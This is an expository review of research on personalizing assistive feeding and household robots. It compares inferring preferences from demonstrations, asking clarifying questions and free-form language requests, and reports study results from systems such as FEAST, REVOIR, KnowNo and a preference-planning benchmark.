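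### One request in FEAST

FEAST takes requests during the meal itself. Jenamani and colleagues store each of the robot's skills, such as picking up a bite or bringing the cup, as a behaviour tree, which is a readable tree of steps and conditions that controls what the robot does next. The trees contain settings with plain names. The tree for picking up food has three of them:

- speed, which can be low, medium or high
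- the time before the robot continues by itself, from 5 to 100 seconds
- whether the robot asks for confirmation, yes or no

If a user says "always move as fast as possible," the tablet converts the speech to text, and FEAST sends it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. The model also receives a short description of the situation, the behaviour trees, and the format its answer should have.

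The robot has to pick up, use and put away a fork, a cup and a mouth wiper, and the trees for these actions have their own speeds. To make the whole robot fast, GPT-4o therefore has to propose a list of edits, such as changing the speed to "high" in the tree for bringing the fork to the mouth. An ordinary program checks that each tree and setting on the list exists. If one doesn't, the program returns the error to the model, which can try up to three more times. Edits that also pass a safety check take effect, and the model writes the user a short summary of what changed.

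The interview participant who wanted the robot to move fast until it got close to their head could get nearly that, because the speeds are separate. They could ask for high speed when the robot picks up food and medium speed when it brings the food to them.

FEAST can also add steps to a tree, but these can only make the robot pause, wait for a gesture, or retract its arm. The other community researcher, Aimee Whitneck, used this at a meal where her companion sat directly across from the robot, so Whitneck had the arm retract after every bite.

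FEAST chooses the order of bites using an earlier system, *FLAIR*. Jenamani, Sundaresan and colleagues (2024) tested it on six realistic plates of food and then used it to feed a care recipient. Before the meal, the user types or says something like "Feed me all of X first, then Y." A language model gets this instruction, the foods on the plate, the actions needed to pick each one up, and a record of the bites so far. It chooses the next bite by balancing the user's wishes against efficiency. Howe asked for apple slices after every two bites of chicken nugget, and Whitneck once asked to alternate chicken and hash browns. A menu could offer "alternate", but it would need many entries to cover everything people might want.

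### How much FEAST covers

Jenamani and colleagues checked FEAST against the 46 types of request from their interviews. By their count, FEAST covers 36, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' robot and 15 for FLAIR.

FEAST's lead comes only partly from language. It can give drinks, hold a cloth ready for wiping the mouth and change its own tools, and each of these counts as a request type that the other two lack. Users need to type or speak for other types, including bite size, the direction in which the fork spears the food, and custom voice prompts. Nanavati and colleagues' menu covers two types that FEAST doesn't. Its users can adjust the arm's stored positions themselves and switch between saved scenes, whereas FEAST's users need a researcher to reload earlier settings. The FEAST team did the scoring and ran the interviews, so the comparison was likely to favour its own robot.

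*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) rates both robots less highly. It acknowledges that Nanavati and colleagues took theirs to many places outside the home and that FEAST offers personalization inside the home, but it describes doing both with one system as an open challenge.

### Six meals and a therapist

After a day of training, Whitneck and Howe each ate three meals with FEAST at home over four days in January 2025, one alone, one in front of the television and one with company. After each meal they filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was, scored from 0 to 100. Whitneck's average was 22 and Howe's was 7, while the average across many other studies is 37. Both felt more in control and more independent than with their caregivers. Howe also said that it took less effort to convey his preferences to the robot than to a caregiver.

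Researchers had to intervene 18 times. Seven of the problems were with hardware, eight with the web page, two with the robot's skills and only one with personalization. The two users, Whitneck and Howe, also asked the researchers 20 questions, 14 of them during their first meals, and many were about how to word a request, so they had some coaching. They were also co-authors who had worked on the project since 2022, and they knew the robot far better than a new user would.

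The team recruited an occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST to make up ten situations, such as a user who can't open their mouth wide, and adapt the robot to each one. This took 13 requests, two questions to the robot, two interventions by researchers and one explanation. The therapist rated the results 5 out of 5 and the ease of getting them 4.6, and preferred the personalized robot to the default in all ten situations. That comparison favored the personalized robot because the therapist had chosen situations that called for a change. The evaluation is better evidence that a newcomer can learn to word requests than that care recipients would be satisfied with the results.

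The requests did not always work first time. These are some of the failures:

| User and request | What FEAST did | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Whitneck: "Feed me As fast as you can" | Sped up drinks and wipes, but not the fork | Asking how to speed up the fork, then naming it |
| Whitneck: "Use button when completing a transfer when taking a sip" | Required the button for bites and wipes as well | A fifth request that named all three tools |
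| Howe: "Top show continue confirmation pages on the web interface" | Kept the pages | "Don't show continue pages" |
| Therapist: "Continue initiating bite transfer without my signal" | Removed a confirmation screen instead | A third wording |

Howe presumably meant "stop". One missing letter made the robot do the opposite of what he wanted, and someone who uses a nose tracker or has slurred speech will probably make more errors like this. Current language models are much better than GPT-4o and would avoid some of these mistakes. Even with GPT-4o, the therapist's own instruction, "Make the robot as fast as possible", worked for every tool on the first attempt.

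Whitneck also wanted more ranch dressing on her potato wedges than on her chicken, but FEAST has a single setting for how deep to dip, so she had to keep changing it between bites. A better model would not have solved this problem, because the robot can only change what its designers have made adjustable, however freely users can talk to it.

Users can also ask for the wrong thing. At her meal with company, Whitneck told the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself. She spent the meal watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and said she would set it much longer next time. FEAST's maximum for that timer is 100 seconds, so she would have to turn the feature off.

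### How slow is "too slow"?

Plain language can be vague. "Too slow" doesn't specify how much faster the robot should go, or even what it should speed up. At one meal, Howe asked FEAST to go faster "in between picking up bites of apple." FEAST moved the arm faster, though he may have wanted a shorter wait.

FEAST found that the language model did better when it first rewrote a complaint as a specific change to the robot's software. For example, "The robot is too slow right now" describes a problem, so the model restated it as a setting to change. Having only three speeds also makes it easier to decide how much faster the robot should go. If it is on medium, the only faster speed is high. The drawback is that users can't choose a speed between the two.

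Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) came to a similar solution in *VoicePilot*. They connected an Obi to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so that users could say "Hey Obi" followed by a request. At first the model could set the arm's speed anywhere from 0 to 80 degrees per second, and the speed changed unpredictably. When the team replaced this range with a scale from 0 to 5, the changes became more consistent and closer to what people expected.

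They then tested the robot with 11 people aged 72 to 91, none of whom had a disability. Only 6 of the 11 succeeded on their first attempt at getting a scoop of food quickly. Six participants had trouble changing the size of the scoop, mostly because Obi has no camera and can't detect how much food is left in the bowl. Some also found that the same command didn't always produce the same result. Even so, the median rating for feeling in control was 7 out of 7. The robot scored 73 out of 100 for overall usability, which the researchers considered decent.

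People may have rated their control highly partly because they could usually correct the robot by speaking to it again. Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding* that the language model receives the user's earlier commands and its own responses with each new request, so it can interpret "a bit faster" relative to the last speed it chose. Users can also tell the arm to pause or stop at any time.

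A scale from 0 to 5 is still coarse for something like pressure on the skin. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, let a language model choose any point on a continuous scale, which the robot builds from recorded movements. In one task, a simulated arm wiped a table at five different heights, and the lower it went, the harder it pressed. In the other, a real arm helped a person fold a T-shirt loosely, moderately or tightly. A neural network reduces each recorded movement to a single number, z, and its training pushes these numbers towards the following relationship:

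|z₁ − z₂| ∝ d(movement 1, movement 2)

Here d is the average difference between the two movements when the robot compares them moment by moment. The result is an evenly spaced scale, so if two wipes differ twice as much as another pair, they are twice as far apart on it.

Someone then labels only the two ends of the dial, for example as "gentle" and "firm." The language model receives these labels, the dial's current position and the user's request, and picks a new position. It is instructed to move the dial by 10% to 20% of its range for "slightly more" and 30% to 40% for "much more." If the dial runs from 0 to 1 and is at 0.5, "slightly firmer" moves it to between 0.6 and 0.7.

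In tests on styles across the whole range, including some not in the training data, TacStyle was at least as accurate as systems that had learned directly from language with a label for every style. It was much more accurate when those systems, like TacStyle, had labels only for the extremes. When Robledo and colleagues asked it five times in a row to fold "a bit more loosely than before", its folds became looser step by step, while the other systems soon settled on one tightness.

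TacStyle can adjust only one setting, so it can't yet handle "wipe firmly but slowly". Another language model wrote all the test requests, and no care recipient has used the system. The designers also assumed what percentage change people mean by each phrase. Someone with sensitive skin might say "slightly firmer" and want a change of 3%. They could ask the robot to ease off again, which works well enough when it is folding a T-shirt, but if it is wiping their face, they will already have felt the extra pressure.

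Users can rephrase a vague request, as Whitneck and Howe did, so vagueness may not be the biggest problem. Whitneck was more concerned about the number of requests. She thought that working out a full set from scratch for every new situation would take too much mental effort, and suggested that users instead describe where and with whom they are eating, so that the robot can propose settings for them to correct.

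## The case for combining inference with questions

Whitneck wanted the robot to propose settings that she could correct. This is close to a third position, that the robot should infer what it can, ask only when the answer would change what it does, and let the user confirm or correct the result. PARAssist already does some of this by letting users choose from a list of inferred suggestions.

The main argument for combining inference with questions is that examples can leave it unclear what the user wants. Suppose a caregiver guides the robot's arm to show it how to bring a diner a cup. The cup stays upright every time, but it passes the diner's face at a different distance each time. The distance may not matter, or the caregiver may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. A robot can't determine which explanation is right from demonstrations alone, as Merker, Walker and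 Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

In one study, the robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a test with a real arm and 12 people, the new demonstrations improved what the robot learned only when it had named the feature. When it gave no reason for asking, or just showed people what it had learned so far, the new demonstrations made what it learned slightly worse. The differences were small, about 4% of the full range of scores. The researchers also told the robot which feature to name, so the test supports naming the feature but doesn't show that the robot can identify it on its own.

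### Button presses and pizza

A robot can also combine explicit feedback with evidence from a person's actions, without asking anything. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm passed ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The person could press one of two buttons to mark the robot's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. The robot also inferred preferences from the person's actions. Someone who puts the cheese on before the sauce, for example, probably wants to be handed the cheese first.

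Candon and colleagues began with 100 simulated people who made ten pizzas each. The average error in the robot's estimate of their preferences was 0.15 when it used both their actions and their button presses, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with button presses alone. But the simulated people rated everything the robot did and never pressed the wrong button.

Next, 21 real people, most of them students, made three pizzas each. They picked their preferences from a list, which covered the order of the ingredients and how many could be on the worktop at once. The researchers ran the learning afterwards on the recorded data:

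| Evidence used | Error in estimated preferences | Robot actions that would conflict with them |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

Using both people's actions and the buttons gave the lowest error, but the differences between the three methods could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and using actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts. The buttons therefore added little to what the robot could infer from people's actions. They may add more for care recipients who can do little of the task themselves.

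### Which question to ask

A robot that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for someone to press a button, but it has to decide which question is worth an interruption. A common method, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) applied to comparisons between robot behaviours in *Asking Easy Questions*, is to pick the question that should reduce the robot's uncertainty most, less the cost of asking:

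value of a question = H(θ) − Σₐ P(a) H(θ | a) − c

Here θ is the user's preference, a is a possible answer and c is the penalty for interrupting the user. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits as −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ). It is 1 bit when there are only two possible preferences and they are equally likely, and 0 when one preference is certain. The middle term is the expected uncertainty after the user answers.

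The diner's three slow bites left the robot at 50/50 between "always slow" and "slow only while talking". Suppose the robot is also 90% sure that this diner wants the cup from the left, that the diner would answer a question about either correctly, and that interrupting the diner is as bad as losing 0.6 bits of information. Asking about speed removes 1 bit of uncertainty, for a net gain of 0.4 bits, while asking about the cup removes only 0.47 bits, for a net loss of 0.13 bits. The robot should therefore ask about speed and bring the cup from the left without asking.

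The value also depends on how well the user can answer. If the diner has a tremor and presses the wrong button one time in three, the answer about speed removes only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the robot shouldn't ask that either. A question that confuses the diner loses value in the same way. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses demonstrations first, then this method, and adds a rule for when to stop asking. With the formula above, the robot stops when no question is valuable enough to justify asking it.

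However, demonstrations can mislead the robot about which questions to ask. If the caregiver's three examples happened to pass close to the diner's face, the robot may infer that it should move close to the face and waste its first questions correcting this. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot keep what the demonstrations taught well and reset the neglected features to unknown. It then asks people to compare two movements and tells them which feature to focus on.

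Twelve people tried this with a simulated arm carrying coffee. Resetting the robot's beliefs and explaining its questions each improved what it learned, and the explanations also reduced people's workload. They rated their physical effort at 3.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 31.7 in a separate group who had guided a real arm by hand. But some disliked concentrating on one feature, and one was unsure how much weight to give it relative to the others. The robot would need to ask more questions to learn these relative weights.

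### When a small doubt matters more

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that reducing uncertainty is the wrong target, because an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving what the robot does. Their system, REVOIR, asks only if the answer should lead to a better enough result to justify the interruption. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask if:

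Σₐ P(a) maxₓ E[G(x, θ) | a] − c > maxₓ E[G(x, θ)]

G measures how good action x is for a user with preference θ. The left side is the expected result if the robot asks first and then chooses the best action, and the right side is the expected result if it acts now.

Suppose the wrong speed would annoy the diner slightly, costing 1 point, while a cup from the wrong side would strain a stiff neck, costing 10. Guessing the speed then loses 0.5 points on average, and guessing the side loses 1 point. If an interruption costs 0.6 points, the two rules give opposite advice:

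| Question | Uncertainty removed, less cost | Loss avoided, less cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Slow when you're not talking too?" | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points |
| "Cup from the left?" | 0.47 − 0.6 = −0.13 bits | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points |

The second rule seems better for assistive robots, because some of their mistakes are much worse than others. But someone has to supply the points. In REVOIR, a language model generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answers and scores the actions that would follow. If the model has no information about the stiff neck, it will score the wrong side as a minor annoyance, and the robot won't ask.

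REVOIR also accounts for whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards. In a test on ambiguous written questions, it asked less often when users could reply to a wrong answer. A diner can likewise correct the feeding speed after one bite, but cannot correct a bite that has already entered the airway.

### Breakfast for 16 simulated people

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an assistant can learn preferences by asking. The assistant makes breakfast in a text-only simulated home for one of 16 invented people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, of which five or six apply to a typical task. A language model plays the person and answers the assistant's questions, while small programs check which preferences the assistant has satisfied.

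Patel and colleagues found that language models asked too few questions, so they trained one to ask more, using a method they called Reflection-DPO. They gave a "teacher" model the person's preferences and hid them from a "student" model. If the teacher added almonds to the cereal and the student didn't, the student had to write a question that would have helped it predict the almonds, perhaps one about toppings. The question went into the training data if it made the student sufficiently more likely to choose the teacher's action.

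Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later ran REVOIR on the same test with the same underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B. These are the results for people who were not in the training data or examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Ask before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
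| REVOIR, with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Teacher, given all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Asking clearly helped, but the choice of questions mattered more than the number. The model that asked before every action wasted some questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. REVOIR did better with about two questions, partly because it started with examples of what other people wanted. Without those examples it satisfied 49.5%, about as many as asking before every action. This is good evidence for combining inference with questions, although the simulated people never got tired of answering.

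Even the teacher violated about a third of the preferences. It sometimes toasted the bread but failed to butter it, and asking about preferences would not have prevented that error. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer such errors.

### A threshold from past cases

REVOIR needs an estimate of how bad each mistake would be, while an earlier system, KnowNo, needs only a target error rate and a set of past cases in which the right action is known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) bases KnowNo on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's confidence, even when unreliable, to choose a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

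For each past case, a language model lists possible actions and gives its confidence in each. The case's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action, so a high score means the model did badly. With 99 past cases and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If a new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

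If the threshold is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a confidence of at least 30%. A user asks for their drink, and the model gives the mug 55%, the glass 35% and the bottle 10%. The mug and the glass remain, so the robot asks which one the user wants. If the model had given the mug 90%, only the mug would have remained, and the robot would have fetched it.

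Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a success target of 75%. It chose the right plan in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it couldn't ask for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of trials, which would mean frequent interruptions for a real user. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, another robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action, so a robot can choose correctly and still fail to carry out the task, for example by dropping a mug.

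The guarantee also holds only on average. If the right option is in the set 95% of the time for nine-tenths of cases and 45% of the time for the rest, the average is still 90%. The second group could be people with rare conditions, and the method would not alert them. The method also treats all mistakes alike, so fetching the wrong mug counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity, but a robot with a 10% error rate would still need a safety limit.

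The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones, for instance because the user's illness has progressed. Someone would then have to collect a new set. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which took them up to four hours to label.

Later work has kept the method and tried to ask fewer or better questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options remain and the robot needs less help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks the robot's proposed actions, and adds learning as an alternative to acting or asking. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) points out that KnowNo determines when to ask but not how to make the question easy to answer. Its robot asks about a single visual feature, such as colour, because people remember such features well.

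### When a feeding robot should ask for help

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, studied a robot that can ask the diner how to pick up an unfamiliar food. This is a question about skill, but it interrupts the meal just as a question about preferences would. The robot has six ways to skewer a piece of food and estimates how likely each is to work, with a margin for uncertainty. It asks if:

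optimistic estimate for the second-best way − pessimistic estimate for the best way > w × predicted workload

The left side is large when the robot's top choice could easily be wrong. The weight w sets how much the diner's effort counts.

To predict workload, Banerjee and colleagues collected ratings from 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without any. A pretend robot interrupted them every minute or two, sometimes while they were adding numbers or transcribing a video. It asked them to name a food, draw a box around it, or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up.

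The team then tested the real robot with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, using banana, carrot and cantaloupe. It mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork. Its success was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and people's workload rose 47% less than with one that always asked. The participant with multiple sclerosis rated the effort as low for all three robots, possibly because they often ask for help in daily life.

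People with limitations and the therapists reported only slightly more workload than the others, at 0.40 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in simulations, the robot asked about 33% of new foods when it used their data, compared with 87% when it used the others' data. The average chance that an attempt would succeed was 34% instead of 67%, barely above the 29% for never asking. Sparing people effort in this way could leave them with a robot that keeps dropping their food. Some diners would rather answer more questions, so diners should probably be able to set the balance between questions and failed attempts themselves.

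### Tiring questions, quick approvals and unnoticed errors

The most obvious objection to asking is that questions tire people. *EgoAsk* (2026), which studies how people teach household robots about their belongings, cites an earlier experiment in which a robot's questions improved its learning but didn't significantly reduce teaching time. The objection is much stronger against a robot that asks 22 questions about breakfast than against one that asks two.

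Users might also approve whatever the robot suggests, especially when they are hungry. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, and Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people answer faithfully. Suppose the robot is 60% sure of a preference and expects the user's answers to be right 90% of the time. A "yes" raises its confidence to 93%. But if the user says yes to everything, the answer carries no information, and the robot's confidence should have stayed at 60%. Asking users to choose between two options might help, because the robot could swap the order and notice if someone always picks the first.

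The most serious objection is that a robot unaware of its own mistake has no reason to ask about it. If it assigns 99% probability to the wrong preference, it will calculate that a question would yield only 0.08 bits of information. Merker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a robot misjudges which features the demonstrations neglected and asks about the wrong ones. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification on the ambiguous written questions once its reasoning effort was above the low setting.

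Conformal prediction offers some protection because it sets its threshold using past cases with known answers. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67% and still met its target. But conformal prediction protects only against the kinds of mistake found in the past cases. For other mistakes, the user has to be able to object without being asked, for example because the robot states the rule it has inferred before planning. If the user needs several seconds to reach a switch, the robot has to wait that long before it moves.

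## How accurately each method captures a preference, and at what effort

Stating an inferred rule gives the user a chance to object and also seems to improve the plan. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring the Unspoken* that AI models made about half as many planning errors when they wrote down the user's preference before planning. Their benchmark, Preference-based Planning, also measures how much better the models do when someone tells them the preference.

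### Fruit on the bed

Each test starts with three recordings of a simulated person doing household tasks, with no explanation. In the first recording of one example, the person puts an orange and an apple on the bed and a DVD on the table. In the second, they put a banana and another orange on the bed but leave a sandwich on the countertop. In the third, they put a strawberry on the bed, a pen on the table and a textbook on the bookshelf. The model then has to decide where to put a grape, a pencil and a banana.

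This person evidently keeps fruit on the bed. Llama 3, a small language model from 2024, put the grape and the banana there, but also the pencil.

The benchmark contains 290 preferences. Of these, 75 concern details of a single action, such as how full to fill a cup. Another 135 concern where things such as fruit go and how to handle them, and 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning only after cooking. The recordings show several habits at once, so the model also has to work out which one matters for the new task.

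Xu and colleagues tested each model under three conditions. In the first, the model planned directly from the demonstrations, with no mention of preferences. In the second, it wrote down the preference it had inferred before planning. In the third, it was given the true preference, as if by a user who could state their wishes perfectly.

### Counting the errors in a plan

The error score is the smallest number of actions someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Suppose the correct plan is to go to the sink, wash the apple, cut it and put it on the table. If the robot only cuts the apple and puts it on the counter, its plan needs two insertions and one replacement, so the error is 3.

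These are the average errors for two of the models. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was given the demonstrations on video, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given a perfect written log of every action and object.

| Model and condition | Placing and handling (about 16 actions) | Order of tasks (about 36 actions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, straight from demonstrations | 8.72 | 24.51 | 16.62 |
| Gemini, stating the preference first | 4.28 | 12.57 | 8.43 |
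| Gemini, given the true preference | 0.16 | 10.24 | 5.20 |
| GPT-5.5, straight from demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 | 14.00 |
| GPT-5.5, stating the preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 | 7.45 |
| GPT-5.5, given the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 4.96 |

For placing and handling objects, both models did clearly better with a perfect statement of the preference than with three examples. They planned almost without error when given the preference, so nearly all their errors with examples came from failing to infer it.

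The order of tasks was harder to get right, and both models still made about ten errors per plan when they were given the preference. The measure exaggerates this difficulty somewhat. Each task has 8 to 20 actions, so a robot that does two ten-action tasks in the wrong order can score 20 errors for what a user would consider one mistake.

### How much writing the preference down helps

When Gemini planned directly from the demonstrations, it often cut fruit without washing it, even though the person in the recordings always washed it first. It was much more likely to include washing after writing down that the user goes to the sink before using the knife.

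But most of the improvement came from prompting Gemini to infer a preference. When Xu and colleagues had it do this silently and output only the plan, the overall error fell from 16.62 to 10.14, about four-fifths of the improvement from writing the preference down. A written preference also lets a care recipient read and correct it.

Users might have to correct the robot often. From video, Gemini named the right preference 58% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 85% of the time. Llama 3 got 70% from written logs, even though it is a much weaker model than Gemini, so the main difficulty is probably recognizing what the person did in the video. Models are getting better at this, since GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, got only 43%.

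Xu and colleagues also removed the demonstrations, so that the models had to guess from the instruction and the scene. GPT-5.5 still named 50% of the preferences, but the average hides a large difference:

| GPT-5.5 | Placing and handling | Order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With three demonstrations | 92% | 78% |
| With none | 82% | 19% |

The demonstrations were essential for learning the order in which someone does things, but they raised accuracy by only ten percentage points for placing and handling. A model that correctly predicts 82% of these placing and handling preferences without any information about the person must be relying on what most people do, which is a poor guide to what many care recipients prefer.

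### Unfamiliar rooms and tidy demonstrations

The accuracy figures above are for new rooms, since a robot needs to apply a preference beyond the room where it learned it. Gemini named 68% of the preferences about order when tested in the same room as the demonstrations, compared with 52% in a new room. For placing and handling, its accuracy was only about three percentage points lower in a new room.

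Xu and colleagues suspect that models working from video partly learn the furniture and background instead of the habit. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5, which received no images, also fell from 87% to 78% on order. Whatever the cause, a robot that learned someone's routine at home might follow it less well after they moved into a care centre.

Real people would probably be harder to learn from than the benchmark's characters. A rule-based program produced the demonstrations, so none came from someone who was tired, in a hurry or copying a caregiver. The models also chose the preference from a list that included the right answer. A home robot has no such list, and any list it made could easily omit a preference such as slowing down for hot soup.

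The main results also exclude the 75 preferences about details of single actions, which are the most like the speeds, distances and pressures that matter when a robot touches somebody. Nothing in the benchmark involves touching a person. The benchmark is good evidence that current models lose accuracy when they have to infer a preference, but the size of the loss could be quite different for feeding or dressing.

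### Three ways of asking ten people

Simulated people don't get tired, so the benchmark can't measure how much effort each method takes. Shankar and colleagues measured that effort with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis that affected their arms. Their conditions included spinal cord injury, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. They averaged 48 out of 91 on a standard measure of physical independence.

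The participants watched videos of a Stretch robot fetching things in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. They then gave their preferences about how fast it should move, how often it should notify them of what it was doing, and how far away it should stay. Each of them tried three methods, in an order that varied from person to person:

- The questionnaire asked them to choose a level for each setting in seven situations. It took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
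- With free feedback, they watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they liked. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds.
- For pairwise comparisons, they chose between two combinations of settings at a time. The researchers stopped them after 30 minutes, when they had done about 41 of the 153 pairs.

After using each method, participants rated their workload on the same questionnaire that Whitneck and Howe filled in after their meals with FEAST. They rated free feedback as less demanding than the comparisons on all six scales.

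The results for free feedback against the questionnaire were less clear. Free feedback took two minutes longer, but people rated it as less mentally and physically demanding and thought they had done better at it. They also reported slightly more effort and frustration with it. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was exhausted from having just done the comparisons. Without that person, both scores favoured free feedback. Because one participant out of ten could reverse these scores, the safest conclusion is that both methods were fairly easy.

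Shankar and colleagues prefer free feedback mainly because someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new ability or situation. This is a reasonable point, though a language model could probably write them. A more lasting advantage of free feedback is that users can bring up things nobody thought to ask about.

### How many comparisons are needed

The study's design put the comparison method at a disadvantage. Each pair took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken almost two hours. Shankar and colleagues used the full set because it allows for people whose choices don't follow one consistent order, but a robot can choose which pairs to ask about and ask far fewer questions.

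Merker and colleagues asked people for only ten comparisons per task. At 44 seconds each, ten comparisons would take a little over seven minutes, about as long as free feedback. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people made 40 comparisons between vibrations in under 13 minutes and rated their workload at only 3.7 out of 20.

These figures don't transfer directly to assistive robots. People can judge a vibration faster than a video of a robot, and Merker and colleagues used their ten questions only to clarify one neglected feature after the robot had already seen demonstrations. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons would demand too much of people with severe impairments, but they didn't test this, so their results are evidence only against asking about every pair.

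Well-chosen comparisons may reduce physical effort more than mental effort. Merker and colleagues' participants, who answered such comparisons, had clearly lower physical effort than the group that had guided a robot's arm by hand, but nothing else about their workload clearly differed. Overall workload was 17.4 out of 100 for the comparisons and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the physical part, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. But someone who can't move a robot's arm at all may still be able to answer a comparison.

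Describing a feeling may also be easier than choosing a number. *PrioriTouch* (2025) tested this with 11 young adults without mobility limitations, while a robot's arm rested against their arm or abdomen. Ten preferred describing how the contact felt to setting its magnitude, and they found it less mentally demanding. But descriptions gave the robot less precise information, which matters more for pressure on someone's abdomen than for how often a robot makes an announcement.

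### From ten people's remarks to 42 rules

Shankar and colleagues' language model went through the kitchen task stage by stage, carrying forward what it had already inferred about the person, before it turned its rules into decision trees. The rule about staying further away when approaching from the side, for example, gives a tree with one question:

- Is the robot approaching from the user's side?
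  - If yes, keep a large distance.
  - If no, keep a medium distance.

Every branch must end in a value the robot permits. The system generated ten versions of each person's trees and used another language model to choose one.

The ten participants' feedback produced 42 rules, and two experts found all 42 in the final trees. This shows that the system can reliably turn rules into trees, but not that the rules were what people wanted, because the model could have misinterpreted their remarks in the earlier step.

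Three occupational therapists with an average of six years' experience checked that step. They were generally satisfied with the reasoning but noticed some misused terms, such as calling part of the robot an "environmental factor". They also thought the system could have anticipated some needs from a person's diagnosis before the person mentioned them. That might save the user effort, but it would mean inferring preferences from a diagnosis.

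The therapists then reviewed the finished trees and judged that they matched users' requests and posed no physical or practical risk. Their scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 90% of cases. That figure measures the therapists' agreement with each other rather than the trees' accuracy.

The participants also approved of their own trees, saying they understood what the robot would do and were willing to use it with those settings. However, nobody showed them other rules for comparison, such as the robot's defaults or another participant's trees. People often accept a sensible-looking summary of what they've said, and some of these participants might have accepted someone else's rules just as readily.

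Nobody tried the rules on a moving robot either. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged simple robot tasks similarly on video and in person, so the videos are a reasonable substitute for watching a robot put a plate on the counter. The study deliberately left out feeding, for which video is a poor substitute because it can't show someone how it feels to have a fork approach their mouth.

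### Why the results can't be ranked

Gemini's 58% and the 42 correct rules out of 42 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that asking people is more accurate. Xu and colleagues invented the preferences, so they could check whether a model had found the right one, but no real person was involved. Shankar and colleagues worked with real people but had no independent way to know what those people wanted. They also didn't compare the final rules with what the questionnaire would have produced, so it is unclear whether the extra two minutes improved accuracy.

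A fair test would collect examples and statements from the same people, build a robot from each, and let the people try both without knowing which was which. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) did something similar with cars. Fifteen students drove in a simulator. On a later day, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, cautious, another student's and their own. Nobody told them their own style was among the four.

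On average, the students preferred a more cautious style than their own, so a car that had learned from their examples would have driven too aggressively for them. Telling the car to "drive like me" wouldn't have worked either. In each traffic situation, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some drivers want a car to copy them and that most prefer a calmer style.

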